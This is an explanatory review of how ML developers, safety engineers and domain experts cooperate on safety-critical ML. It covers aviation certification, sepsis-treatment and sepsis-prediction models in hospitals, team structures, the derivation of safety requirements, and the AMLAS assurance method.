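The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how evidence about a real but modest neural network could satisfy the rules. Collins built the network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, along with details of its data, training and test results. They recorded the agreed method in an "issue paper", a document the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case.

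*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the company worked with the FAA for over a year and that the goal was to test the certification path itself. Collins chose an easy case. Engineers could presumably check the network's answers against the calculation it replaced, whereas no formula gives the right answer for a photograph of a sign.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's strategy as applications first and EASA's as standards first. The strategies differ in emphasis, since EASA also handles early projects through special conditions. Both agencies began with frozen models in less critical functions, and EASA will not initially accept ML in level A or B components. EASA also refuses to lower a model's level simply because the model is part of a larger system. It is unclear whether EASA would accept the argument that two level D networks can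 make a level C sign reader.

The regulators also have different complaints about the draft standard. EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support new European rules. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, and to reflect practice across the industry.

The FAA has a more fundamental complaint, that the committee puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. One of these characteristics is "precision", which the FAA defines in a third way, as how closely the model's output matches the expected output.

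The sign reader shows why both kinds of evidence are useful. Its test score of over 99% is evidence about the product, but only a record of the process shows how the team split its images. A team could also document every step perfectly and still produce a network that fails in low sun.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, which would have to pay for two approvals if the regulators don't agree, so they have a reason to stress that cost. But their account of the disagreement is specific and doesn't criticize either side.

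Neither regulator has finished its rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. EASA released its latest guidance paper for comment in June 2026. The paper discusses systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and it also covers reinforcement learning, which the first edition of the joint standard excludes.

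In the United States, an advisory subcommittee told the FAA in 2022 that industry needed a published, phased plan for ML guidance (Pham, 2023, *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*). The FAA published a roadmap in 2024, but it did not include detailed certification rules.

### Misunderstanding or caution?

A report planned for six months took almost two years, and the shared vocabulary took five. These delays give some support to the idea that the professions struggled to understand each other. Regulators may also still lack expertise. In September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that aviation authorities consider setting up groups that combine safety, certification, data, legal and other specialists.

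By 2021 the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, DEEL and the joint committee had all identified much the same obstacles, which suggests that certifiers and ML developers already shared an understanding of the basic problem. They still couldn't solve it. EASA's guidance, for example, calls for numerical bounds on how well a model will perform on new data, and EASA managed a two-year project, MLEAP, that looked for practical ways to demonstrate such bounds. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify ML confidently.

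Ford and the FAA appear to disagree about how new the problem is, but this may partly reflect different assurance levels. Ford told the panel, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance", while the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on ML states that safety assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Ford's product was level D, where the old objectives can mostly be met. The FAA's statement fits the higher levels better.

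Aviation also had earlier experience with neural networks. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used them to help fly a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. Johann Schumann, a co-author of the sign-reader papers, also co-wrote a 2010 survey of neural networks in high-assurance systems, so the later researchers knew about this work. But their first case study mentions the survey in only one sentence and takes its development process from newer EASA reports. They had a technical reason to start afresh, because some of the earlier controllers kept learning in flight, which both their method and the draft standard exclude.

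Caution better explains why the standard stops at level C than why rules for levels C and D have taken seven years. Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2022 that existing standards could already cover level D, and the FAA has since agreed on a method for one such product. Part of the delay probably comes from having to reach consensus on a document that covers aircraft, drones and air traffic control. DO-178C also took many years, even though it involved no trained networks. Sorting the 1,800 ballot comments into requests for definitions and requests for methods nobody has would give better evidence about the cause of the delay than the dates do.

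## What happens when medical ML meets clinical safety rules?

ML developers in aviation have to persuade certifiers who know aircraft, but in medicine, doctors and nurses hold much of the knowledge about what causes harm, and few of them have training in ML or safety engineering. The gap is therefore between three groups, and a project with experts from only two of them can still miss a danger that the third would recognise.

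### Who knows what could harm a patient?

Manufacturers of medical devices, including software that counts as a device, normally manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. Their risk managers do much the same job as a carmaker's safety engineers. The standard requires the people who do this work to be competent and, where appropriate, to have experience of the device, its use and its technology. Its terms differ from those car engineers use. In ISO 14971, a hazard is any potential source of harm, such as a powerful drug, and a patient's exposure to it is a "hazardous situation".

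England also requires manufacturers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, under a standard called DCB0129. The officer must be a registered clinician who knows risk management, and is responsible for approving the safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the same of hospitals that install the software. The officer can connect clinicians with safety engineers, but neither standard requires the officer to know anything about ML.

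Regulators have asked for broader teams. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good ML practice, the first of which calls for multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life. An international forum of regulators issued its own version in January 2025. Both documents are guidance, and neither specifies which professions a team needs or how much authority each should have. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2021) studied how one ML product reached the European market. They report in *Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps* that regulators generally approve or reject a product without explaining how to meet their requirements with ML.

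### A hazard in the treatment of sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they don't agree on the best doses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes an attempt to learn the doses from the records of intensive care patients. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for the actions that earn the most reward over time, so nobody has to label the right treatment for each patient.

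McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt this system at the University of York. At each step, their program chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. For 35% of patients, it recommended a jump between no vasopressor and the highest level, a change of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors had made such a jump for 2.6% of patients. A sudden rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden fall can make blood pressure collapse.

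McDermid and Jia used the example to illustrate a three-layer model of who should do what. They call it a sandwich, with the ML work in the middle.

| Layer | Who does most of the work | Their task in the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Safety engineers and clinicians | Identify the hazard and write a requirement |
| ML safety | ML specialists | Change the model to meet the requirement, and measure the result |
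| Safety-critical software | Software safety specialists | Check the code for programming errors |

In the top layer, the hazard was a "sudden change in vasopressor dosage". The resulting requirement was to make dosage changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between steps less frequent, closer to how often doctors made them.

The ML specialists then had to work out why the program made such jumps. It chose each dose from a description of the patient's current state, and that description didn't include the change from the previous dose. A doctor would hardly think of this cause, and a safety engineer would need to know how reinforcement learning works to find it. McDermid and Jia added the change in dose to the description. They also added a penalty to the loss function, which they call the cost function. In outline,

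new cost = old cost + penalty for any change in dose above 0.75.

After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden change fell from 35% to 7.87%. The bottom layer used Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, because a coding error could undermine the evidence from the other two layers.

In this example, a fact that any intensive care nurse knows became a term in a formula. But the requirement was only that the rate be "closer to" the doctors', with no set limit, so a fall to 20% would also have met it. The final rate was still three times the doctors' rate. McDermid and Jia call the new version much safer. That is fair compared with the old version, but they tested the new one only on old records and for only one hazard.

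Two members of the 2017 team, Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Celi, are intensive care doctors, who would certainly have known that vasopressor doses should change gradually. But the project seems to have lacked a step in which somebody asked them what the program must never do and told the developers. The three-layer model provides that step, though it is less clear how well it works between people who don't understand each other, since McDermid and Jia covered all three layers themselves.

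The lesson did reach some ML researchers. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) presents a simplified sepsis-treatment problem for comparing learning algorithms, and its list of limitations cites the York work on sudden changes in dose. The benchmark still lets an algorithm choose treatments from the current state alone, so it could score well with doses that no doctor would give. The paper warns readers not to draw conclusions about real patients from the benchmark.

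### When the safety rule calls doctors unsafe

Komorowski and Jia later worked together on a different program, the AI Clinician, which also recommends fluids and vasopressors. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they and their colleagues used expert opinion and medical literature to define four dangerous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made each one in a large set of American intensive care records.

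| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid, and no vasopressor, for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose for high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

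Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have had good reasons for decisions that look unsafe in this table. Doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, and some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose. The records don't include these reasons, so neither the rule nor a program trained to follow it can distinguish a mistake from a good decision. A safety engineer who saw only this table might conclude that doctors endanger most patients with low blood pressure.

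The original AI Clinician's reward depended only on whether patients survived for 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions, the original program recommended 20,079, and the retrained program recommended 18,929. The retrained program's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only 6% lower than the original program's, a much smaller improvement than in the York example.

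For their four decisions, Festor and colleagues chose cases of too much or too little of each drug, and they acknowledge that many other hazards remain. None of the four was a sudden change in vasopressor dose, although Jia had worked on that hazard two years earlier. The retrained program could therefore pass all four checks and still make the sudden dose changes that worried McDermid and Jia. Even a team with clinicians, safety researchers and ML specialists needs a systematic way to search for hazards, because each expert will mainly think of the familiar ones.

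### Oravizio and the locked room

Oravizio is software that helps surgeons and patients decide whether to replace a hip or knee. It estimates the patient's risk of infection within one year, and of a repeat operation or death within two years. Solita, a Finnish software company, developed it with a specialist hospital. Granlund, who works for Solita, and colleagues describe it as the first software of its kind to carry the CE mark, which it needs to be sold in the European Union.

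The work began as research. Data scientists had more than 30,000 patient records and over 750 possible variables, and they narrowed down the variables with help from the hospital's clinicians. They trained models on operations from 2008 to 2015 and tested them on those from 2016 to 2018. Splitting the data by date is better practice than the carmaker's random split, because a hospital will use the model on patients who come after those in the training data.

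Solita planned for regulation by choosing a model whose reasoning people could follow and locking it so that it could not keep learning after release. The company already had a certified medical software process that followed ISO 14971, and risk managers normally took part in the decision to release a product.

That process did not cover the ML work. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital kept its data on an isolated system that only a few approved data scientists could access. The software developers and risk managers worked at Solita and received the finished model through a network drive. Much of the data preparation and training was manual, partly because the decision to turn the research into a product came only midway through the project.

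Granlund and colleagues identified these weaknesses in a review after the first release, when stricter European rules were about to take effect. The risk managers lacked direct knowledge of how the data scientists had prepared the data, mostly because they had no access to the records and a business decision came late. Training in ML would not have given them that access. The team didn't consider the separation a problem, because the team was small and its members worked closely together. Granlund and colleagues report no harm from the separation, though their account comes from inside the company.

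They propose an automated process that would retrain the model inside the hospital, compare it with the previous version and send Solita the new model with a validation report. Data scientists would have to step in only when the data looked wrong. This would make each version easier to reproduce and check. Risk managers would also come to rely mainly on the report to judge the model, so somebody has to decide in advance which results it must include, such as separate figures for patients with rare conditions.

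### Sepsis Watch and the telephone

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried computer alerts for patients who were getting worse, but staff grew tired of the alarms and patients did no better. In 2015, clinicians there proposed a new system to detect sepsis early. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, describes how the system went into use in November 2018 as Sepsis Watch.

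Before anyone wrote code, clinicians, statisticians, data scientists and IT leaders worked together to design the model and how staff would use it. They decided to send the alerts to rapid response nurses, who already dealt with emergencies throughout the hospital. A nurse sees the at-risk patients on a tablet, reads their records and calls the doctor in the emergency department, who decides whether to treat.

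For three months before the launch, the model ran on live data without triggering these calls. During this time, the team set the alert threshold and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases to see whether the threshold made sense. An ML developer working alone could have calculated the model's accuracy at every threshold but could not have known how many calls a nurse has time to make.

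Sendak and colleagues write that doctors had to learn how to develop and evaluate ML models, while data scientists had to learn about sepsis and hospital data. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or more than four years of work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped.

Some problems with Sepsis Watch appeared only in use. At first, the nurses passed treatment reminders to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon had them call the bedside nurse directly. An early design of the app let staff hide a patient for 12 hours, and a later one kept every patient visible. A hazard analysis would probably have considered what happens if a hidden patient gets worse, yet Sendak and colleagues mention no safety engineer on the team. The team also worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision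 support and not as a diagnostic device, which presumably exempted it from the risk management that device rules require.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports on interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid. Nurses often waited for more information before calling a doctor, which used up some of the warning time the model was meant to provide. One nurse said that many people, including doctors, saw a patient with stable vital signs and didn't understand that the alert was a prediction.

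The doctors had noticed a problem with the alerts that the model's test score would not show. One said that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection. Sendak and colleagues had included tests and treatments among the model's inputs because they improved its performance. But a doctor who orders blood cultures already suspects an infection, so an input that raises the model's test score can also make its alerts less useful. The team needed both the ML developer's and the doctor's knowledge to understand why.

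Other complaints had nothing to do with the model. Doctors disliked calls that interrupted their work, and one nurse said the doctors "don't know who we are". Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, a study of the same project, found that the nurses did much of the often unnoticed work that made the system function, such as dealing with the hospital's professional hierarchy. A safety engineer would count the nurses as part of the system, so replacing them with an automatic message would require a new analysis even if the model stayed the same.

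The 15 interviewees all came from one hospital and volunteered to take part, and four had helped to design Sepsis Watch, so the interviews may understate the difficulties. Sendak and colleagues don't report whether patients did better; they left that to a later trial.

### The same sepsis model in different hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it with data from 405,000 patient encounters. University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients and measured an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is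 no better than chance.

According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all 38,455 stays. By these figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but added, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." A doctor could have told Epic's developers that a billing code is a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The developers may have known this and used the codes anyway because every hospital has them. The problem became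 public in 2021, three years after the tool's release.

The first model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise an alert after a doctor had already started treatment, much like the calls about blood cultures at Duke. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that tests at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* similarly finds that several of Epic's models performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

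Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version beat the first at all four, but its results still varied widely.

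| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because many of those patients score between 14 and 37.

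Patient mix affects alerts in two ways. The first is arithmetic. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If a share *p* of patients has sepsis, then

share of flagged patients with sepsis = 0.6*p* / [0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)].

The same model's sepsis alarms would be correct 31% of the time in a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, but only 12% of the time where 2.2% do. The second hospital would therefore get far more false alarms per real case.

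MetroHealth had a better share than Michigan, although by this reasoning it should have had a worse one, because the second effect outweighed the first. Michigan's data came from a large specialist hospital, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. The model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model recognises sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long hospital stay.

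The model also depends on laboratory routines, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before that. Faster laboratory results might help these patients more than a better model would. Wong and colleagues left them out of their performance figures. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught at the chosen threshold from 60% to about 42%.

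### Is this the same gap?

Much of the knowledge missing at Duke and in Epic's first model was about one hospital's patients, laboratory and telephone habits, so these failures look different from a conflict between ML developers and safety engineers. Neither a course in ML nor safety engineering experience at a carmaker would have taught someone that going through the charge nurse is a poor way to reach staff at the bedside.

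Safety engineers are nevertheless familiar with the questions that expose such problems. A model trained on one group of patients and used on another is outside its operational design domain. STPA is meant to find problems such as a correct alert reaching the wrong nurse. Medicine therefore supports the claim that ML developers can mistake a good component for a safe system. It gives weaker support to the idea that the solution is for ML developers and safety engineers to learn each other's field, because in a hospital both would still need to consult nurses.

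Knowledge alone has not been enough either. Wong and colleagues report figures from Epic showing that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used its first model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Some may not have known about the results, but a hospital can also keep an old model because replacing it takes money and staff time.

Medical studies often don't collect the data that would separate these causes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of 11 studies of systems in use, found that only two had planned to monitor harm to patients in a structured way. None reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the software's advice. A record of each override, with the clinician's reason, would help a hospital tell a wrong prediction from a correct one that came too late or reached the wrong person.

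## Which ways of organising teams and sharing documents have been tried?

Clinicians and data scientists designed Sepsis Watch together, while Oravizio's risk managers received a finished model through a network drive. A safety engineer who works with the developers every day will learn how the model works, but may find it hard to tell them it isn't ready. An outsider can say so more easily, but may not know where to look for problems.

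### How companies divide the work

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how data scientists and software engineers divide the work on products that contain trained models. It draws on interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations, from startups to large technology companies. The study was not about safety engineers, so its findings apply to them only by analogy. But safety engineers need some of the same things from ML developers as software engineers do, such as a clear account of what the model can do and when it fails.

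Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and then designed a product around it. Another 13 started with the product, and two developed both in parallel. When the model came first and a separate team built the product, the product team joined late and had little negotiating power. Hazards depend on the whole product, so a safety engineer at such a company would probably also join after the main design choices had been made. Some respondents to Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey complained of joining that late.

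Often no team took responsibility for testing the whole system. Several model teams said their responsibility ended when they delivered a model they had tested for accuracy. At several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the finished system either. Some companies gave the job to an existing quality assurance team that had never tested an ML product.

Model teams rarely received requirements for anything except accuracy and data security. Some expectations were impossible to meet, as when a project manager wanted to claim that a product had no false positives. Confusion also arose because data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers took it to mean response time.

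Putting everyone in one team did not always help. The only data scientist on an eight-person team building a health product for a government felt somewhat isolated. A lone safety engineer among ML developers could easily feel the same way.

### Four places to put a safety engineer

Nahar and colleagues recorded which teams had more negotiating power but not who could stop a release, so the third column of this table is mostly inferred from each role.

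| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | Who can stop a release | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate safety department reviews finished models | The model, its test results and a description of its data | The department, if managers have given it that power | Reviewers arrive too late to change the design, or cannot see how the developers made the data |
| A safety engineer works inside the ML team | Hazards, design choices and doubts, mostly in conversation | Usually the team's own manager | The engineer is isolated, or starts to share the team's deadlines and blind spots |
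| An intermediary translates between the groups | Requirements in one direction and test results in the other | The intermediary, if the role includes formal approval | The intermediary misunderstands one of the two fields, and nobody else can tell |
| An independent team tests the model | Requirements go to both teams, and the finished model goes to the testers | The test team, if a failed test blocks the release | Both teams work from the same mistaken requirement |

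Oravizio had something close to the first arrangement. Its risk managers could object to a release, but they hadn't seen how the data scientists prepared the data, so they were poorly placed to judge when to object.

England's clinical safety officers are intermediaries with the authority to approve the safety case, but they are not required to understand ML. McDermid and Jia's three-layer model also needs somebody to carry requirements from one layer to the next. Nahar and colleagues saw benefits where managers understood both software engineering and ML and could align the teams. Such people may be hard to find, and a company that relies on one of them has a problem when that person leaves.

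A company can combine these arrangements. A safety engineer inside the ML team can influence the design while it is still easy to change, and a separate team can later test a product it did not help to build. Using both seems best for a system that could kill someone, but it is also the most expensive option.

### Why testers should collect their own data

The National Academies advise companies to separate the people who verify and validate a system from those who write its requirements and build it. For ML, they extend this traditional rule to the data, advising that the test team write its own data requirements for each ML component and collect its own data.

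According to the Academies, this independence is also an important way to validate the requirements. If several teams write requirements separately and largely agree, that suggests the requirements are valid, whereas disagreement probably means somebody has overlooked something.

The Academies give no formula for agreement, but ecologists use one for a similar problem, estimating how many animals live in an area from two separate catches. Suppose the developers list 40 dangerous scenarios and the testers list 50, with 25 on both lists. The testers found 25 of the developers' 40, or 62.5%. If they also found 62.5% of all the dangerous scenarios, then

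total number of scenarios ≈ 50 ÷ 0.625 = 80.

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 of an estimated 80 scenarios, so about 15 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will think of the obvious scenarios and may overlook the same strange ones.

Independent data also help in testing the software that checks whether a car is still inside its operational design domain. The software's measured error rate is unreliable unless the test images represent the conditions outside that domain, such as every type of fog. The Academies consider representative images easier to ensure when independent teams specify and collect the data.

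### Turning a hazard into a number

Machine-learning developers and safety engineers both need requirements they can test. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research on how to write them. A safety requirement for an ML component must cover the data as well as the model's performance, and it must be traceable to a requirement for the whole system.

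Familiar ML metrics are a poor substitute for such requirements. Recall, the share of real objects that a model finds, does not translate directly into safety, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation. Missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty road than on a busy one. The labels used to calculate recall may also be unreliable. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81% of the time.

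Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a safety engineer can get from a hazard to a number. The example is a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The engineer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then divides by the number of signs the car will pass. With invented figures of one acceptable miss and 200 signs,

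acceptable chance of missing a sign = 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%.

The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches. The engineer therefore also needs to know the frame rate, how many detections the car's software requires before it acts, and how far the car travels while braking on a bad road. Hawkins uses such factors to derive the requirement that the component detect stop signs in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

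An ML developer could apply this requirement to each sign separately or to the pooled frames from all signs. In the first case, the car has many chances to see every sign. In the second, a detector can pass even if it never sees 1 sign in 20, which would mean ten missed signs per 1,000 miles instead of one, using the invented figures.

The requirement for false detections is worse. Hawkins writes that where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows a detector that reports a stop sign in 98% of such frames, though it is surely meant to require the right answer in more than 99% of them. A related paper that Hawkins co-wrote avoids the problem by requiring the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame.

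Even the clear version needs an explanation. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate allows a false detection about every three seconds. This is acceptable only if the car waits for several detections before braking and the errors don't cluster. A red advertisement that looks like a stop sign, for example, could fool the detector in every frame.

These calculations still have no settled method. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers an initial one for aircraft because current guidance does not make clear how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target. The National Academies also list the lack of better tools for specifying data as a research gap.

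### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building an ML component and its safety case at the same time. AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a section of the safety case. The team starts from a template that states a claim, such as "the data are sufficient", and lists the evidence needed to support it.

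| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the component and its surroundings, and lists the safety requirements it must meet | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. ML requirements | Translates these into measures that developers can train and test for | Score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, including in rain, fog and glare |
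| 3. Data | Specifies the data, then creates separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Use only signs found on British roads |
| 4. Training | Trains several models, records the reasons for its choices and selects one | Choose the best balance between missed and imaginary signs |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently, on data the developers have not used | Add fog until the score falls below 0.90 |
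| 6. Deployment | Tests the model on the car's own computer and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit |

In the second stage, safety engineers' requirements become ML developers' targets. The accuracy measure in the example, mean average precision, combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance, but their own example uses one. A model could miss more signs and keep its score by making fewer false reports. The team therefore also has the harder task of showing that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements.

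The third stage gives developers a better answer than the interviewees in Heyn and colleagues' study received when they asked how much rain and snow to include. The team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of general lighting, damage to the sign and objects blocking it. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Some of these are impossible, but the team needs images of all the others. In the example, the available photographs came from Germany and included too little heavy rain, so the developers had to remove irrelevant signs and add artificial rain.

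Developers usually want a balanced training set, but testers should include more than the normal share of difficult images in the verification data to find out where the model fails. One example is a partly hidden sign on a dark, foggy road. An ML developer might consider such a test unfair because it doesn't match what the car will usually encounter.

A team may have to return to the first stage after reaching the last. One team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the software was in use, they found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Their original hazard analysis had missed this hazard, so they reopened the analysis.

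Shahbeigi and Hawkins, one of the creators of AMLAS, criticise the method because it specifies what teams should demonstrate but gives no detailed techniques for writing the requirements. AMLAS also mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. Paterson and colleagues did not design it for large language models.

### One requirement in SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who had not developed it. Their false-alarm requirement shows how the stages connect. Because ghost braking is a hazard, they limited false alarms to one per thousand images. To meet this limit, the developers included harmless objects such as cones in the data and set a confidence threshold. On the separate verification images, the model passed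 only with the safety cage, which cut false alarms to 0.015%.

A safety engineer who doubts the 0.015% figure can trace it back to the hazard and check each step. An ML developer can see that the confidence threshold affects whether a car brakes for no reason in front of a lorry.

The data are the weakest part of this chain. Borg and colleagues found that using a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. Real streets contain statues, shop-window dummies and posters of people, while a simulator contains only the objects someone added. The result is therefore good evidence about simulated cones but much weaker evidence about real shopping streets.

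Reading about one requirement at a time can also mislead. The safety cage that fixed the false alarms made the component miss more pedestrians, mostly the construction worker. Someone who followed only the false-alarm requirement would see a complete success. Borg and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the fourth stage. The whole team has to agree on the formula that developers use to choose between candidate models, because it determines how many more missed pedestrians are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

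### An extension to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning program creates its own data as it tries things out, so nobody can inspect a finished dataset beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case by replacing its three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the system.

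Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers tested it in 1,000 missions with random starting positions. The verification team ran 500 more, then another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
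|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

An independent team repeated the developers' kind of random test, and the vehicle passed every time. It failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The testers found this problem by asking which situation would be hardest for the vehicle.

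One of the two failures could be bad luck. A success rate of 57.6% is 144 missions out of 250, only six short of the target, and a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would do at least this badly in about a quarter of such tests. The time in unsafe zones missed its target by more, but Imrie and colleagues report only averages for it, while their requirement of no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone sounds like a limit for every mission. If the vehicle spent 32 steps in unsafe zones in half the missions and none in the other half, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the limit. So even the developers' passing result doesn't show that the vehicle met the requirement.

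### Feedback after release

A safety case records what a company believed at the time of writing. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for companies to update the case as they learn more. According to the National Academies, every claim in the case needs evidence and a chain of reasoning, and the case must cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards.

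Safety performance indicators are measurements that help a company check whether those claims still hold. Wagner and Gittleman (2026), in *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations*, give examples such as how often the automated system disengages, how accurate its perception is and how plausible its predictions are. They argue that when an indicator crosses its threshold, a company should investigate the cause instead of looking for somebody to punish. Otherwise employees have a reason to hide bad numbers.

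An indicator might have revealed problems with Uber's test cars. The company could have counted how often its software changed the label of a single object, or how often people walked somewhere the software had not predicted. The cars had driven the Tempe route so often that it would have had plenty to count. But someone had to think of counting these events, and for the changing labels that probably took knowledge from both professions.

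Indicators also require data from products in use. Only 11 of the 28 organisations in Nahar and colleagues' study collected such data, and the model team did not always have access to it. At the other 17, a safety engineer who wanted an indicator would first have to persuade somebody to pay for the equipment and software to measure it.

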